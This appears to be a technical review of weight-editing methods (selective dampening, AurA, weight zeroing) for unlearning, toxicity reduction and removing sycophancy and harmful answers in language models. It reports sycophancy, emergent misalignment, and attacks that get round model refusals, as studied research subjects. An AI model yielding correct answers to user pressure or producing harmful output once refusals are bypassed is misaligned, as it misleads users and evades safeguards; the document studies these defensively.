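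The search covered α from 0.1 to 100 and λ from 0.1 to 5, which includes gentler settings such as α = λ = 1, where the rule has no jump. After 50 trials, Foster and colleagues chose much harder edits. This suggests that softer edits did worse on these tasks, but the evidence is weak because the paper does not report how close the alternatives came.

### Dampening against selective pruning

The obvious test is to compare selective pruning and dampening at the same α. No table in the 2023 paper or its appendix does this, and the follow-up papers discussed here give no figures for it either.

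The nearest thing to a direct comparison of pruning and dampening is a plot by Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) in *Parameter-Tuning-Free Data Entry Error Unlearning with Adaptive Selective Synaptic Dampening*. They searched over α and λ on the rocket task. Changing λ made no notable difference to accuracy or the membership attack, except at λ = 0, where accuracy dropped significantly. Setting λ = 0 turns dampening into selective pruning, so they take the drop as support for dampening. They suggest that a zeroed weight can act like a dead neuron.

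This result comes from one class on one network, and the explanation is doubtful. At α = 10, λ = 0.1 reduces every selected weight to below 1 per cent of its original value. A network's output changes continuously with its weights, so removing what remains should have very little effect. A likelier cause is that the search also varied α. At α = 0.5, for example, λ = 0 deletes weights that matter more to the other classes than to rockets, while λ = 1 leaves those weights unchanged. The plot may therefore show a benefit from dampening over pruning at low α, but that benefit wouldn't carry over to the published settings.

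Cho, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *FiCABU*, repeat the case against the crudest pruning rule and don't compare dampening with selective pruning in the main experiments, but their results add evidence about which weights to select. The weights SSD selects cluster in the later layers, so they ran it from the last layer backwards and stopped once accuracy on the forget set reached chance. On CIFAR-20, for most of the classes they tried, this left ResNet18 with 93.1 per cent accuracy on the retained data, against 92.3 for ordinary SSD and 97.0 for the original model. On faces, stopping early cut the computation by about 99.9 per cent, so editing little more than the final layer was probably enough.

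Their other change multiplies both α and λ by a factor that is larger for layers closer to the input. The factor cancels in λ/α, so the upper limit on β is the same at every depth. Early layers get more protection mainly because fewer of their weights pass the threshold.

### Setting α automatically

Since the best α differs between classes, Schoepf and colleagues proposed an adaptive version of SSD. It fixes λ at 1 and sets α so that a chosen percentage of weights passes the threshold. The percentile is

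$$p = 100-\log\left(1+100\,\frac{|D_f|}{|D|}\right)$$

where $|D_f|/|D|$ is the forget set's share of the data. If the logarithm is natural, forgetting 1 per cent of the data edits the top 0.7 per cent of weights, and forgetting 10 per cent edits the top 2.4 per cent. (The printed formula for α divides importance on all the data by importance on the forget set, which appears to be upside down.) The logarithm reflects an assumption that similar examples share weights, so forgetting more of them takes proportionally fewer edits.

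The adaptive version fixed SSD's worst failures. When the baby class of CIFAR-100 was forgotten, accuracy on the other classes was 76.1 per cent, compared with 44.1 for SSD. The Vision Transformer still recognised 36.9 per cent of lamps after SSD and none after the adaptive version. In other cases the adaptive version did slightly more damage than SSD. When ResNet18 forgot the natural scenes class of CIFAR-20, accuracy on the rest was 79.3 per cent, compared with 82.3 for SSD.

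On the sea pictures in CIFAR-20, the adaptive version did worse than SSD by Schoepf and colleagues' own standard, closeness to the retrained model. It reduced ResNet18's accuracy on them to 34.2 per cent, compared with 75.4 for SSD and 91.5 for the retrained model. Schoepf and colleagues also count this result as a success, because the adaptive version "performs stronger unlearning" there.

### Limits and later tests

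Foster and colleagues acknowledge that SSD offers no mathematical guarantee of forgetting and that badly chosen settings can damage the model. Without a repair step, repeated deletions also eventually weaken the model's other abilities. Large forget sets cause the same problem. Schoepf and colleagues trained networks to predict delivery delays with some deliberately wrong labels, then used the adaptive version of SSD to forget the mislabelled orders. This raised the largest network's test accuracy from 86.2 to 87.1 per cent when 2.5 per cent of labels were wrong, but lowered it from 86.6 to 82.5 per cent when 10 per cent were wrong.

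SSD's results also vary greatly from one trained network to another. The original tests could not show this because they used a single starting network for each class-forgetting task on CIFAR. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained 75 ResNet18 networks from different random starts and ran SSD on each. When SSD forgot whole classes, accuracy on the remaining classes had a standard deviation of about 11 points between networks (an average variance of 120), compared with about 0.2 points for three methods that use further training.

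Lanyon and colleagues also found an error in the original code. It averaged the gradients within each batch of pictures before squaring them, so opposite gradients could cancel. There is probably more cancellation in a batch drawn from all the data, which mixes many classes, than in a batch of rockets. This would inflate the importance ratio and push β below the lower limit derived above. With the error corrected and α still at 10, accuracy on the retained classes varied somewhat less between networks, but accuracy on the forgotten class now varied by about 21 points. One likely reason is that a forgotten class in CIFAR-20 is 5 per cent of the data, so the true ratio can't exceed 20, and it reaches 10 for few weights. Lanyon and colleagues did not search for a better α.

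Wrong importance estimates can do damage that dampening doesn't prevent. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, report that using SSD to remove the effects of maliciously altered training images reduced accuracy by 5.68 per cent on average and occasionally by up to 20 per cent. They attribute this to weights whose importance to the retained data SSD wrongly estimates as almost zero. The ratio for such a weight is huge, so the dampening rule selects it and gives it a β close to zero. Without changing the dampening formula, a different importance estimate and a new way of choosing the settings together reduced the average loss to 1.41 per cent and removed more of the attack.

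*The WMDP Benchmark (2024)*, a test of knowledge useful for building weapons or attacking computers, adapted SSD to language models by basing the importance scores on log-perplexity. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) then tried the same 36 combinations of α and λ on Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in every order of the options, so its accuracy on them started at 100 per cent. For each method, they chose the setting that removed as much hazardous knowledge as possible while keeping at least 99 per cent of the original accuracy on general knowledge.

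SSD removed almost nothing. The model still answered 99.44 per cent of the biology questions and 98.91 per cent of the cybersecurity questions, a loss of three questions on each test. The limit allowed only three mistakes on the 305 general questions used with the biology test. But RMU, which trains the model to scramble its internal activations on hazardous text, reduced the biology score to 50 per cent under the same limit.

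The best settings for SSD were again close to hard pruning, with β below 0.002 for biology and 0.01 for cybersecurity. The biology setting had α = 0.5, which selects even weights that are nearly twice as important to the retained text as to the hazardous text. Since the model lost so little of either ability, the edit probably reached few weights or few layers. The combinations also included much softer edits, such as α = λ = 1, but none removed more within the limit.

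## Toxic language: muting neurons against turning them down

In 2024, Suau and colleagues at Apple compared zeroing neurons with turning down the same selection of neurons to reduce toxic language. The work on image classes had never made this direct comparison for weights. Suau's group tested seven language models with 1.5 to 40 billion parameters. Turning neurons down removed more toxicity than zeroing them in five of the models and less in the other two.

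### Finding neurons that react to toxic text

The method treats every neuron as a crude detector of toxicity. Suau and colleagues ran each model on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Wikipedia comments from the Jigsaw collection. For each comment, they recorded each neuron's highest value at any token, before the non-linearity. They used these values to compute the neuron's AUROC, the chance that a random toxic comment produces a higher value than a random non-toxic one. A useless detector scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Suppose a neuron peaks at 5 and 3 on two toxic comments, and at 4, 2 and 1 on three non-toxic ones. The toxic comment has the higher value in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

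Their "neurons" are the outputs of every feed-forward matrix, including both the hidden neurons and the values that each block adds to the residual stream. MPT-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, has 655,360 neurons by this definition.

AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so a neuron that rises by a tiny amount on every toxic comment gets a perfect score, even if it barely affects the rest of the network. Taking the highest value also gives longer comments more chances to score high, so a difference in length between the two sets would distort the ranking. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, later averaged over tokens instead and found this more robust (*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, 2024).

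### Three ways to edit them

The first edit zeroes the k neurons with the highest AUROC. The second multiplies the same k neurons by a constant β. The third, AurA, has no k to choose. It edits every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 and gives each its own factor:

$$\beta = 1 - 2\,(\text{AUROC} - 0.5)$$

| AUROC | β |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 |

In practice, AurA never mutes a neuron completely. The smallest β was roughly 0.2 to 0.3 in the models that Suau and colleagues examined, so the best detectors had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.9.

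The formula also limits the harm from selecting neurons by mistake. With 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments, chance typically moves an unrelated neuron's AUROC about 0.014 away from 0.5. Many unrelated neurons therefore score just above 0.5, and AurA reduces their outputs by only 2 or 3 per cent.

### The sweep on MPT-7B

To measure toxicity, Suau and colleagues had each model complete 5,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts 25 times each, writing up to 20 tokens per completion. A classifier then checked the completions for toxic text. The score is the share of openings that led to at least one toxic completion, which makes the test strict. The original MPT-7B scored 0.333. If every opening were equally risky, a model would get that score with only 1.6 per cent of its completions toxic.

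Zeroing a small number of neurons lowered toxicity a little. Beyond about 2,000 neurons, or 0.3 per cent of the total, both toxicity and perplexity rose. Scaling neurons down with β = 0.5 kept perplexity low for up to about 4,000 neurons.

| Edit on MPT-7B | Neurons edited | Toxicity divided by | Perplexity (originally 5.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | Best k | 1.1 | 6.04 |
| Constant β, best value | Best k | 2.3 | 6.90 |
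| AurA | All with AUROC above 0.5 | 1.8 | 6.32 |
| Zeroing | All with AUROC above 0.5 | not given | over 1,000 |
| Constant β, best value | All with AUROC above 0.5 | not given | over 1,000 |

Under the quadratic rule, halving 4,000 equal neurons should do half the damage of zeroing 2,000, for the same effect on toxicity. In the actual results, halving had a larger advantage than that. No acceptable amount of zeroing cut the toxicity score by more than 13 per cent, whereas the best soft edit more than halved it. Zeroing therefore failed to reduce toxicity enough, and it also did more damage. Suau and colleagues attribute this to muted neurons no longer passing context to later layers.

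They also halved the outputs of five random sets of neurons. This raised perplexity but left toxicity almost unchanged. Since the random neurons were also active enough to affect the model, activity alone does not explain why the chosen neurons stood out.

The last two rows of the table show why AurA needs a separate β for each neuron. Its set is much larger than the best k, and a constant factor strong enough to reduce toxicity also scales down all the neurons in the set by chance. Some of these may be the critical neurons whose loss makes a model collapse. Their values hardly depend on the text, so their AUROC should be close to 0.5, and AurA would leave them nearly unchanged.

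AurA's main advantage over a well-chosen constant is convenience, because finding the constant required a search over both k and β for each model. The constant removed more toxicity but raised perplexity more, and neither result is clearly better.

### Where zeroing did better

| Model | Zeroing: toxicity divided by | Zeroing: change in perplexity | AurA: toxicity divided by | AurA: change in perplexity |
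|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 1.1 | −0.17 | 1.3 | −0.96 |
| Falcon-7B | 1.1 | −0.01 | 2.1 | +0.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 1.0 | −0.01 | 1.6 | +0.24 |
| MPT-7B | 1.1 | +0.06 | 1.8 | +0.34 |
| MPT-30B | 1.1 | +0.06 | 1.6 | +0.26 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.9 | +1.94 | 1.7 | +1.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 | +0.54 | 2.2 | +0.72 |

For zeroing, Suau and colleagues chose the k for each model that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity by less than 2. They chose it on the same benchmark they report, which if anything favours zeroing, so a badly chosen k does not explain the method's poor results on the first five models. The perplexity limit seems to have mattered only for Llama-2. In the first five models, toxicity stopped falling when perplexity had hardly changed.

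On Mistral-7B, zeroing removed more toxicity than AurA and raised perplexity less. When the researchers tried constant factors β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the best value for Mistral was 0. They suspect the architecture is the reason, since Mistral and Llama-2 both have feed-forward blocks with a second input matrix, but they leave the question open.

Another possible explanation for Mistral's result is that a soft edit helps less when only a few neurons produce the behaviour. In Suau and colleagues' comparison of three models with about seven billion parameters (Mistral, MPT and Falcon), Mistral had the fewest neurons that detect toxicity but the strongest single detector. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the comparison did not include Llama-2.

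On Llama-2, the two edits raised perplexity almost equally, and zeroing removed far more toxicity. It also cost more general ability. Average accuracy on five question-answering and common-sense tests fell from 0.531 to 0.489 with zeroing, compared with 0.529 with AurA. (The results for the separate tests average 0.529 for the original and 0.531 for AurA, so the main table probably swaps the two. Either way, AurA had almost no effect on the average.)

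### Losses that the averages hide

The model chooses among given answers in four of the five tests. In the fifth, TriviaQA, it has to write the answer, and the results there are much worse.

| TriviaQA, % correct | Original | Zeroing | AurA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 49.0 | 31.8 | 46.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.3 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 38.2 | 37.9 | 22.7 |
| MPT-7B | 27.5 | 28.2 | 18.1 |

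Llama-2 lost 17.2 points with zeroing and only 2.6 with AurA, even though perplexity had risen by the same amount. Mistral also lost more with zeroing, which weakens zeroing's apparent advantage on that model. On Falcon and MPT, however, AurA caused the losses. Falcon-7B lost 15.5 points, but its average over the five tests fell by only 2.4 because its score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, rose by 5.4.

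Suau and colleagues found that some of the loss came from longer answers. The test required an exact match, so it accepted "Baltimore" and rejected "The Orioles come from Baltimore". They attribute at least half of the drop to this, but by their own figures, accepting such answers reduced the loss on Falcon-7B from 15.5 points to about 9, so longer answers explain less than half of it.

Human raters also tended to find text less coherent with AurA. For each of the seven models, five raters compared completions of 100 openings with and without AurA. On average, they judged the AurA version less toxic 35 per cent of the time and more toxic 14 per cent of the time. They judged it less coherent 32 per cent of the time and more coherent 14 per cent. The coherence gap was widest for Llama-2, where raters found the original more coherent in 50 per cent of cases and the AurA version in 7 per cent.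 They did not rate any completions from models with zeroed neurons, so it is unknown which edit produces text that reads better.

The human ratings are useful because the automatic toxicity scores may be too favourable. Suau and colleagues write that they checked the classifier's training data for overlap with the data they used to choose neurons. But they list Jigsaw's 2018 comments among that training data, and their toxic sentences came from the same collection. The chosen neurons and the classifier may therefore reflect the same definition of toxicity. This would make both edits look more effective than they are, so it should matter less when comparing them.

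Prompts can also still elicit some toxic language after AurA is applied. Falcon-7B-instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, originally had a toxicity score of 0.385. An instruction to write like "a combative, unethical, and foolish person" raised the score to 0.767, and AurA reduced that only to 0.697. Across twelve hostile instructions, AurA halved toxicity on average. The researchers suggest that the prompts on which AurA works less well draw on ideas such as foolishness, which the Jigsaw comments labelled toxic do not necessarily cover.

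### Turning a neuron down only some of the time

AurA scales a neuron on every input, including harmless ones. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) instead edit a neuron only when its value is typical of the target. They compute the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's values on examples of the target, and apply the edit only when the value is within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean.

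The researchers targeted topics rather than toxicity. In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, and the researchers tried to remove one class at a time. They edited 30 per cent of the channels in the residual stream near the end of the network. The table shows how much perplexity rose from its original 7.0.

| Edit | Applied to every value | Applied only within the range |
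|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| β = 0.5 | 2.9 to 3.7 | 0.55 to 0.81 |
| β from 0 at the mean to 0.5 at the edges | not tested | 0.41 to 0.61 |

Restricting the edit to a range limited the rise in perplexity more than softening the edit did. Zeroing values within the range raised perplexity by 0.9, while halving every value raised it by about 3. But perplexity on Wikipedia text understates the side effects. When Haider and colleagues halved values to remove one of the 14 classes, accuracy on that class fell by about 97 points whether they edited every value or only those within the range. Accuracy on the other 13 classes, which the edit was supposed to leave intact, fell by 41 points when they edited every value and by 28 points within the range.

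The likely reason is that the range for one class also contains many values from the others. If a neuron's values are normally distributed with the same spread on target and other examples, an AUROC of 0.9 means that the two means are about 1.8 standard deviations apart and the target's range contains roughly 75 per cent of the other values. The best AUROC that Suau and colleagues found for toxicity was about 0.9, so a range this wide might not spare much harmless text. This calculation is rough because they scored each comment by its highest value, whereas a range rule acts on single tokens.

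In the last row of the table, the multiplier depends on the neuron's value and is never above 0.5 inside the range. Every value in the range therefore changes at least as much as it would with a fixed β of 0.5, yet perplexity rose less. This contradicts the idea that smaller changes do less damage. Haider and colleagues do not explain the result, but interactions between neurons might account for it.

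Another drawback of a range rule is that it has to check each value while the model runs, so someone who downloads the model could leave the check out. AurA's factors can instead go permanently into the weights.

### The same rule for images and text

In *SGM*, Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025) applied AurA's formula to models that take both images and text. They generated toxic descriptions of images, rewrote each one into a harmless version, and used the resulting 2,163 pairs to compute every neuron's AUROC. In the main test, they asked for offensive descriptions of held-out images. The share of harmful responses from LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, fell from 45.0 to 4.5 per cent. The edited model refused only 0.2 per cent of requests, so refusals do not explain the drop. Its score on a general test of image understanding fell from 25.1 to 23.4.

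Wang and colleagues also tried factors computed from text alone. On the same 313 examples, this version and the one using images and text each gave harmful responses 6 per cent of the time. But 161 of the text-only version's responses were shorter than 50 tokens, compared with 3 for the other version. The text-only version also kept only 78.7 per cent of the original model's general score, while the other kept 92.9 per cent. A low rate of harmful responses can therefore come partly from a model that stops writing early. Wang and colleagues did not try zeroing the same neurons, so their results support AurA's formula but do not help in choosing between a hard and a soft edit.

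### How much of the behaviour these neurons explain

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, object to methods based on activation statistics, including AurA, because a neuron can detect toxicity without producing it. Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Experts*, add that edits to individual neurons are unstable and depend on context. The random-neuron control partly answers the first objection by showing that the top-ranked neurons affect toxic output as a group, but it does not show that each of them does. Some might respond to toxic text by making the next words milder, so turning them down would be a mistake.

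Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model to prefer the better of two answers, can reduce toxicity. An earlier explanation was that it does so by quieting a few toxic neurons. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in four models. In each, they found the 256 neurons whose output weights point most strongly in a direction associated with toxicity. They set these neurons to the average values they had after DPO and left the rest of the original model unchanged. This reproduced only 2.5 to 24 per cent of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

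Zeroing or AurA might achieve more than these figures show, because the test moved the neurons only as far as DPO had moved them and selected them by their output weights instead of by AUROC. Still, the test suggests that toxicity is spread over far more than a few hundred neurons, which is consistent with the weak results of zeroing a small set in most models.

Yang and colleagues traced most of the remaining effect to four groups of neurons. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its value multiplied by how strongly its output weights point in the toxic direction. Either factor can be negative, and their signs determine the last column below.

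| Output weights point | Value before DPO | Effect of DPO on the value | Effect of scaling towards zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Lowers it | Less toxic |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Lowers it further | More toxic |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Raises it | Less toxic |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Raises it further | More toxic |

Scaling neurons towards zero reduces toxicity, as DPO does, in only two of the four groups. The other two already work against toxicity, and DPO strengthens them, which would require a β above 1. Setting only the first two groups to their post-DPO values reproduced 98 per cent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, about 62 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, and 12 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Setting all four groups reproduced between 85 and 121 per cent. A β of zero can move a neuron further than DPO did, so only turning neurons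 down might achieve more than these figures suggest, though probably with more side effects.

Rodríguez and colleagues remove the restriction by adding an offset. Their method, Linear-AcT, replaces a neuron's value a with ωa + b, and chooses ω and b so that the values on toxic text match those on non-toxic text as closely as possible. If a neuron averages 5 on toxic text and 3 on non-toxic text with the same spread, the method subtracts 2. A β of 0.5 would instead reduce the averages to 2.5 and 1.5, both below the neuron's normal average of 3. An offset can also raise a neuron's value when it is too low on toxic text.

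Linear-AcT reduced toxicity 7.5-fold on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 2.0-fold for AurA, and 4.3-fold on Llama-3-8B, compared with 3.1-fold. The offset may not explain the whole difference, because Linear-AcT also averages over tokens and fits each layer after editing the earlier ones, so that each fit accounts for the changes already made.

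## Harmful answers and sycophancy: zeroing a very small set of weights

Zeroing neurons did little to reduce toxic language in most of the models that Suau and colleagues tested. Two studies from 2026 had more success by zeroing much smaller, more carefully chosen sets of individual weights. This substantially reduced sycophancy and harmful answers while barely changing most benchmark scores. These results are the strongest case for hard pruning, because if zeroing a set of weights does almost no damage, there is little damage to avoid by scaling them down instead. Both studies also found side effects that did not show up in the benchmark scores.

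### An early version with neurons

In 2024, Pochinkov and Schoots introduced Selective Pruning, an early method for removing a skill from a language model by zeroing neurons. It scores each neuron n by

$$\text{Score}(n)=\frac{I(D_{forget},n)}{I(D_{retain},n)+\epsilon}$$

where I is usually the neuron's average absolute value on a dataset and ε is again a small constant. They zeroed the highest-scoring 2 per cent of feed-forward neurons, recomputed the scores on the damaged model, and repeated this until no neurons were left.

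The main target was computer code, with general text as the retain set. In OPT-6.7B, a Meta model, next-token accuracy had fallen by about 35 per cent on code when it had fallen by 5 per cent on general text. When the fall on code reached 80 per cent, the fall on general text was 20 per cent. Perplexity on general text doubled when perplexity on code increased 64-fold. That doubling is a lot of damage compared with the 28 per cent rise in perplexity from deleting half of LLaMA-7B's weights with Wanda.

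The results also depended on the model and on which part of it they pruned. In OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between the loss on code and the loss on general text was 59.6 points with feed-forward neurons and 28.4 with attention neurons. In Pythia-1.4B, the two gaps were about equal, at 46.2 and 46.6. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, makes neurons more specialised. OPT's developers used dropout and Pythia's did not, but the models differ in other ways too.

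Smaller cuts did much less damage. Zeroing 0.5 per cent of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5 per cent of the attention neurons in Llama-2-7B reduced the number of toxic comments from 15 in 1,000 to none, and MMLU accuracy fell only from 33.6 to 33.0 per cent. But a second step of the same size reduced MMLU accuracy to zero and raised perplexity above 100,000. Nothing in the first step's results indicated that this would happen. Pochinkov and Schoots guessed that they had removed "critical neurons" with large activations that interact with normalisation, and later work on massive activations is consistent with that guess. Selecting neurons by a ratio score does not reliably avoid removing such neurons.

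They also compared Selective Pruning with SSD, the dampening method for image classifiers. After each method removed the rocket class, accuracy on the other classes was 89.4 per cent with Selective Pruning and 88.9 with SSD, compared with 89.8 originally. For mushrooms the figures were 89.5 and 88.6, but the pruned model still recognised 3 per cent of the mushrooms. Zeroing did slightly less damage, but this is weak evidence against soft edits because SSD's published settings make it close to hard pruning and the two methods edit different parts of the network.

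### A thousand weights for sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with the user too readily. In the factual kind, the model gives up a correct answer because the user seems to believe a wrong one. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tried to remove it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by zeroing 1,000 weights in each.

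For each model they collected 512 examples in which it knew the right answer but gave in to the user. They then scored every weight w by

$$S_{prune}(w)=\text{average of}\left(-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}\right)$$

where ℓ is the loss on the sycophantic answer. This is SNIP's weight-times-gradient product with its sign kept, so a large positive score marks a weight whose removal should make the sycophantic answer less likely. A score without the sign would also pick weights that work against sycophancy, which is probably what went wrong in *Fairness Pruning*.

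A second score, used to protect other abilities, averages |w·∂ℓ/∂w| over 512 neutral examples, half of them factual questions and half general instructions.

Shapira and colleagues excluded from pruning the 0.005 per cent of weights in each matrix with the highest protection scores. They ranked the remaining weights within each matrix by pruning score and zeroed the 1,000 with the highest percentile ranks in the whole model. In Llama, this protects about 350,000 weights and deletes one weight in every seven million. Ranking by percentile spreads the deletions roughly in proportion to the size of each matrix, so each layer loses about 31 weights.

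The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer under pressure from the user.

| Gives in to the user, % | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Qwen, original | Qwen, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, familiar wording | 57.4 | 37.5 | 51.3 | 29.4 |
| New dataset, familiar wording | 58.9 | 39.0 | 52.4 | 31.7 |
| User objects after the model has answered | 84.7 | 48.6 | 38.1 | 14.8 |
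| User gives an argument for the wrong answer | 89.7 | 55.4 | 72.1 | 45.5 |

The edit worked on kinds of pressure that were absent from the examples used to choose the weights, so it did more than suppress particular phrases. It only reduced the behavior, since Llama still gave in more than a third of the time on every test.

As a control, the researchers zeroed 1,000 random weights from the same matrices, matched for size. This never changed the rate by more than half a point on any of twelve tests in either model. They seem to have used only one random draw per model, but a 20-point effect is far too large for an unlucky draw to explain.

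They also compared pruning with a system prompt that asked the model to check the user's claims before agreeing, and with steering.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, % | Original | Pruned | Random weights pruned | Prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to the user | 57.4 | 37.5 | 57.4 | 21.8 | 55.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 85.0 | 84.4 | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.4 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 74.2 | 73.4 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 73.8 |
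| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 77.6 | 74.4 | 77.4 | 65.6 | 76.0 |
| MMLU | 57.0 | 57.7 | 57.1 | 35.9 | 45.0 |
| TriviaQA (written answers) | 62.4 | 61.6 | 63.2 | 37.2 | 21.6 |
| HumanEval+ (writing code) | 64.0 | 64.6 | 61.6 | 59.1 | 62.8 |

The prompt reduced sycophancy more than pruning did on this test, but it badly hurt factual accuracy. It was also much less effective when the user gave an argument, where Llama's sycophancy rate was still 79.2 per cent. On Qwen it barely worked, lowering the basic rate only from 51.3 to 48.3 per cent. Steering had little effect in either model, but the researchers applied it at a single token in a single layer, so a stronger version might do better.

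The losses from pruning are near the limit of what these tests can detect. The BoolQ, HellaSwag and OpenBookQA scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests that each test had 500 questions. If so, the pruned model lost three questions on BoolQ, four on HellaSwag and 16 on OpenBookQA. If a tenth of the OpenBookQA answers changed between right and wrong, a net change of 16 or more would happen by chance about one time in thirty. One such result in twelve tests is not very surprising, but OpenBookQA closely resembles the questions used to choose the weights, so a small real loss is plausible. Qwen's clearest loss was on MMLU, where pruning lowered its score from 67.9 to 64.3 per cent, while random pruning left the score at 67.5.

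### The cost to useful corrections

None of those benchmarks tests whether a pruned model can still accept a correction. Shapira and colleagues suspected that pruning would make models worse at this, because they see factual sycophancy as an excess of the useful ability to revise an answer when new information arrives. They therefore gave the pruned models claims from sources described as reliable, such as textbooks and experts. The table shows, in log-odds, how far a claim moved the model towards the answer that the claim supported.

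| Shift in log-odds | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Qwen, original | Qwen, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

A shift of 6.14 multiplies the odds of an answer by about 460, and a shift of 2.86 multiplies them by about 17. In Llama, pruning weakened the effect of useful corrections by 53 per cent and that of the user's false claims by only 35 per cent. Qwen had a better trade-off, with reductions of 25 per cent for useful corrections and 42 per cent for false claims, but the loss of useful corrections was still large. Both models could still learn from examples in the prompt. When the researchers replaced the labels in a classification task with nonsense words, accuracy hardly changed.

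To see whether the two behaviours share weights, they repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights selected, 38.8 per cent were the same as before in Llama and 30.2 per cent in Qwen. Selecting for sycophancy again with new examples gave an overlap of 84.7 per cent in Llama and 69.9 per cent in Qwen, while selecting for factual recall gave about 1 per cent.

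Part of this damage may have occurred because none of the protected examples involved a correction from a reliable source. Adding such examples would tend to protect the shared weights, and most of the 1,000 are not shared. The study does not report this experiment, and it concludes that separating the two behaviours will probably require further training. Prompts and steering have the same problem. Across models and methods, changes that made a model less likely to follow the user usually made it less likely to follow a reliable source too.

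### Harmful answers

The sycophancy edit uses a method that Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) developed to study harmful answers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, they looked for the weights that produce such answers when someone gets around a model's refusals.

They generated harmful answers with a copy of the model that no longer refused, and computed the signed score on those answers. They computed the absolute score on ordinary instructions, then used set difference to choose the weights to zero. The edit zeroed 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the parameters, which is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion parameters and at least 40 times as many as in the sycophancy edit.

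Orgad and colleagues tested the edited models with eight kinds of attack on their refusals. An automatic grader scored each answer from 0 for harmless to 1 for fully harmful and useful to the person asking. The table covers one of the harshest tests, in which the model could no longer refuse. It shows the largest reduction in the score that the edits achieved while lowering TriviaQA accuracy by no more than 5 or 10 points.

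| Model | Harm score before | Reduction, at most 5 points lost | Reduction, at most 10 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.79 | 82.3% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.64 | 95.2% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.66 | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B, before DPO | 0.60 | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after DPO | 0.64 | 83.1% | 94.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.66 | 12.2% | 39.7% |

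These figures are the best results from a search, measured on requests from the same collection as the examples used to choose the weights. The edit reduced harmfulness less on new requests, which were the harshest test. Llama's score fell by about half, from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. This is still a large effect for so few weights.

The last three rows suggest that safety training produces the small, separable set of weights. Mistral's developers did not explicitly train it to refuse, and pruning could not remove much harm from it without losing too much general ability. The OLMo checkpoints are successive training stages of one model, and the separation became much cleaner after the stage that taught it to prefer safe answers. Orgad and colleagues note that these comparisons don't fully separate the effect of safety training from that of more training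 in general. Size also matters. In the Qwen family, pruning could not separate harmful answers from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters, and at 7 billion it could do so only with a significant loss of general ability.

Not every ability has such a set. When the researchers used the same method on factual recall, factual accuracy and harmful output fell roughly in proportion. The method worked better on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad advice makes it behave badly in general. Zeroing a small set of weights before that training reduced the general misbehaviour, although the model still learned to give the bad advice.

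### Controls and costs

Two controls show that the choice of weights mattered. Zeroing random weights of similar size from the same matrices left both harmfulness and general ability unchanged over three draws. The other control kept the top-ranked weights and zeroed the same number just below them in the ranking. This reduced harmful output less than zeroing the top-ranked weights did, and the difference grew in harsher tests and in larger models. In Llama, zeroing the lower-ranked weights also damaged instruction following more. So the ranking is informative even near its top, and extending the cut further down gives less benefit.

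This pruning damaged general performance more than the pruning for sycophancy did. Llama's perplexity rose from 6.8 to 7.1, its TriviaQA accuracy fell from 68 to 64 per cent, and its average on a set of reasoning tests fell from 63 to 58 per cent. If these are the six reasoning tests that the study lists, guessing would score about 37.5 per cent, so the pruned model lost about a fifth of its above-chance score. Qwen2.5-14B had similar losses.

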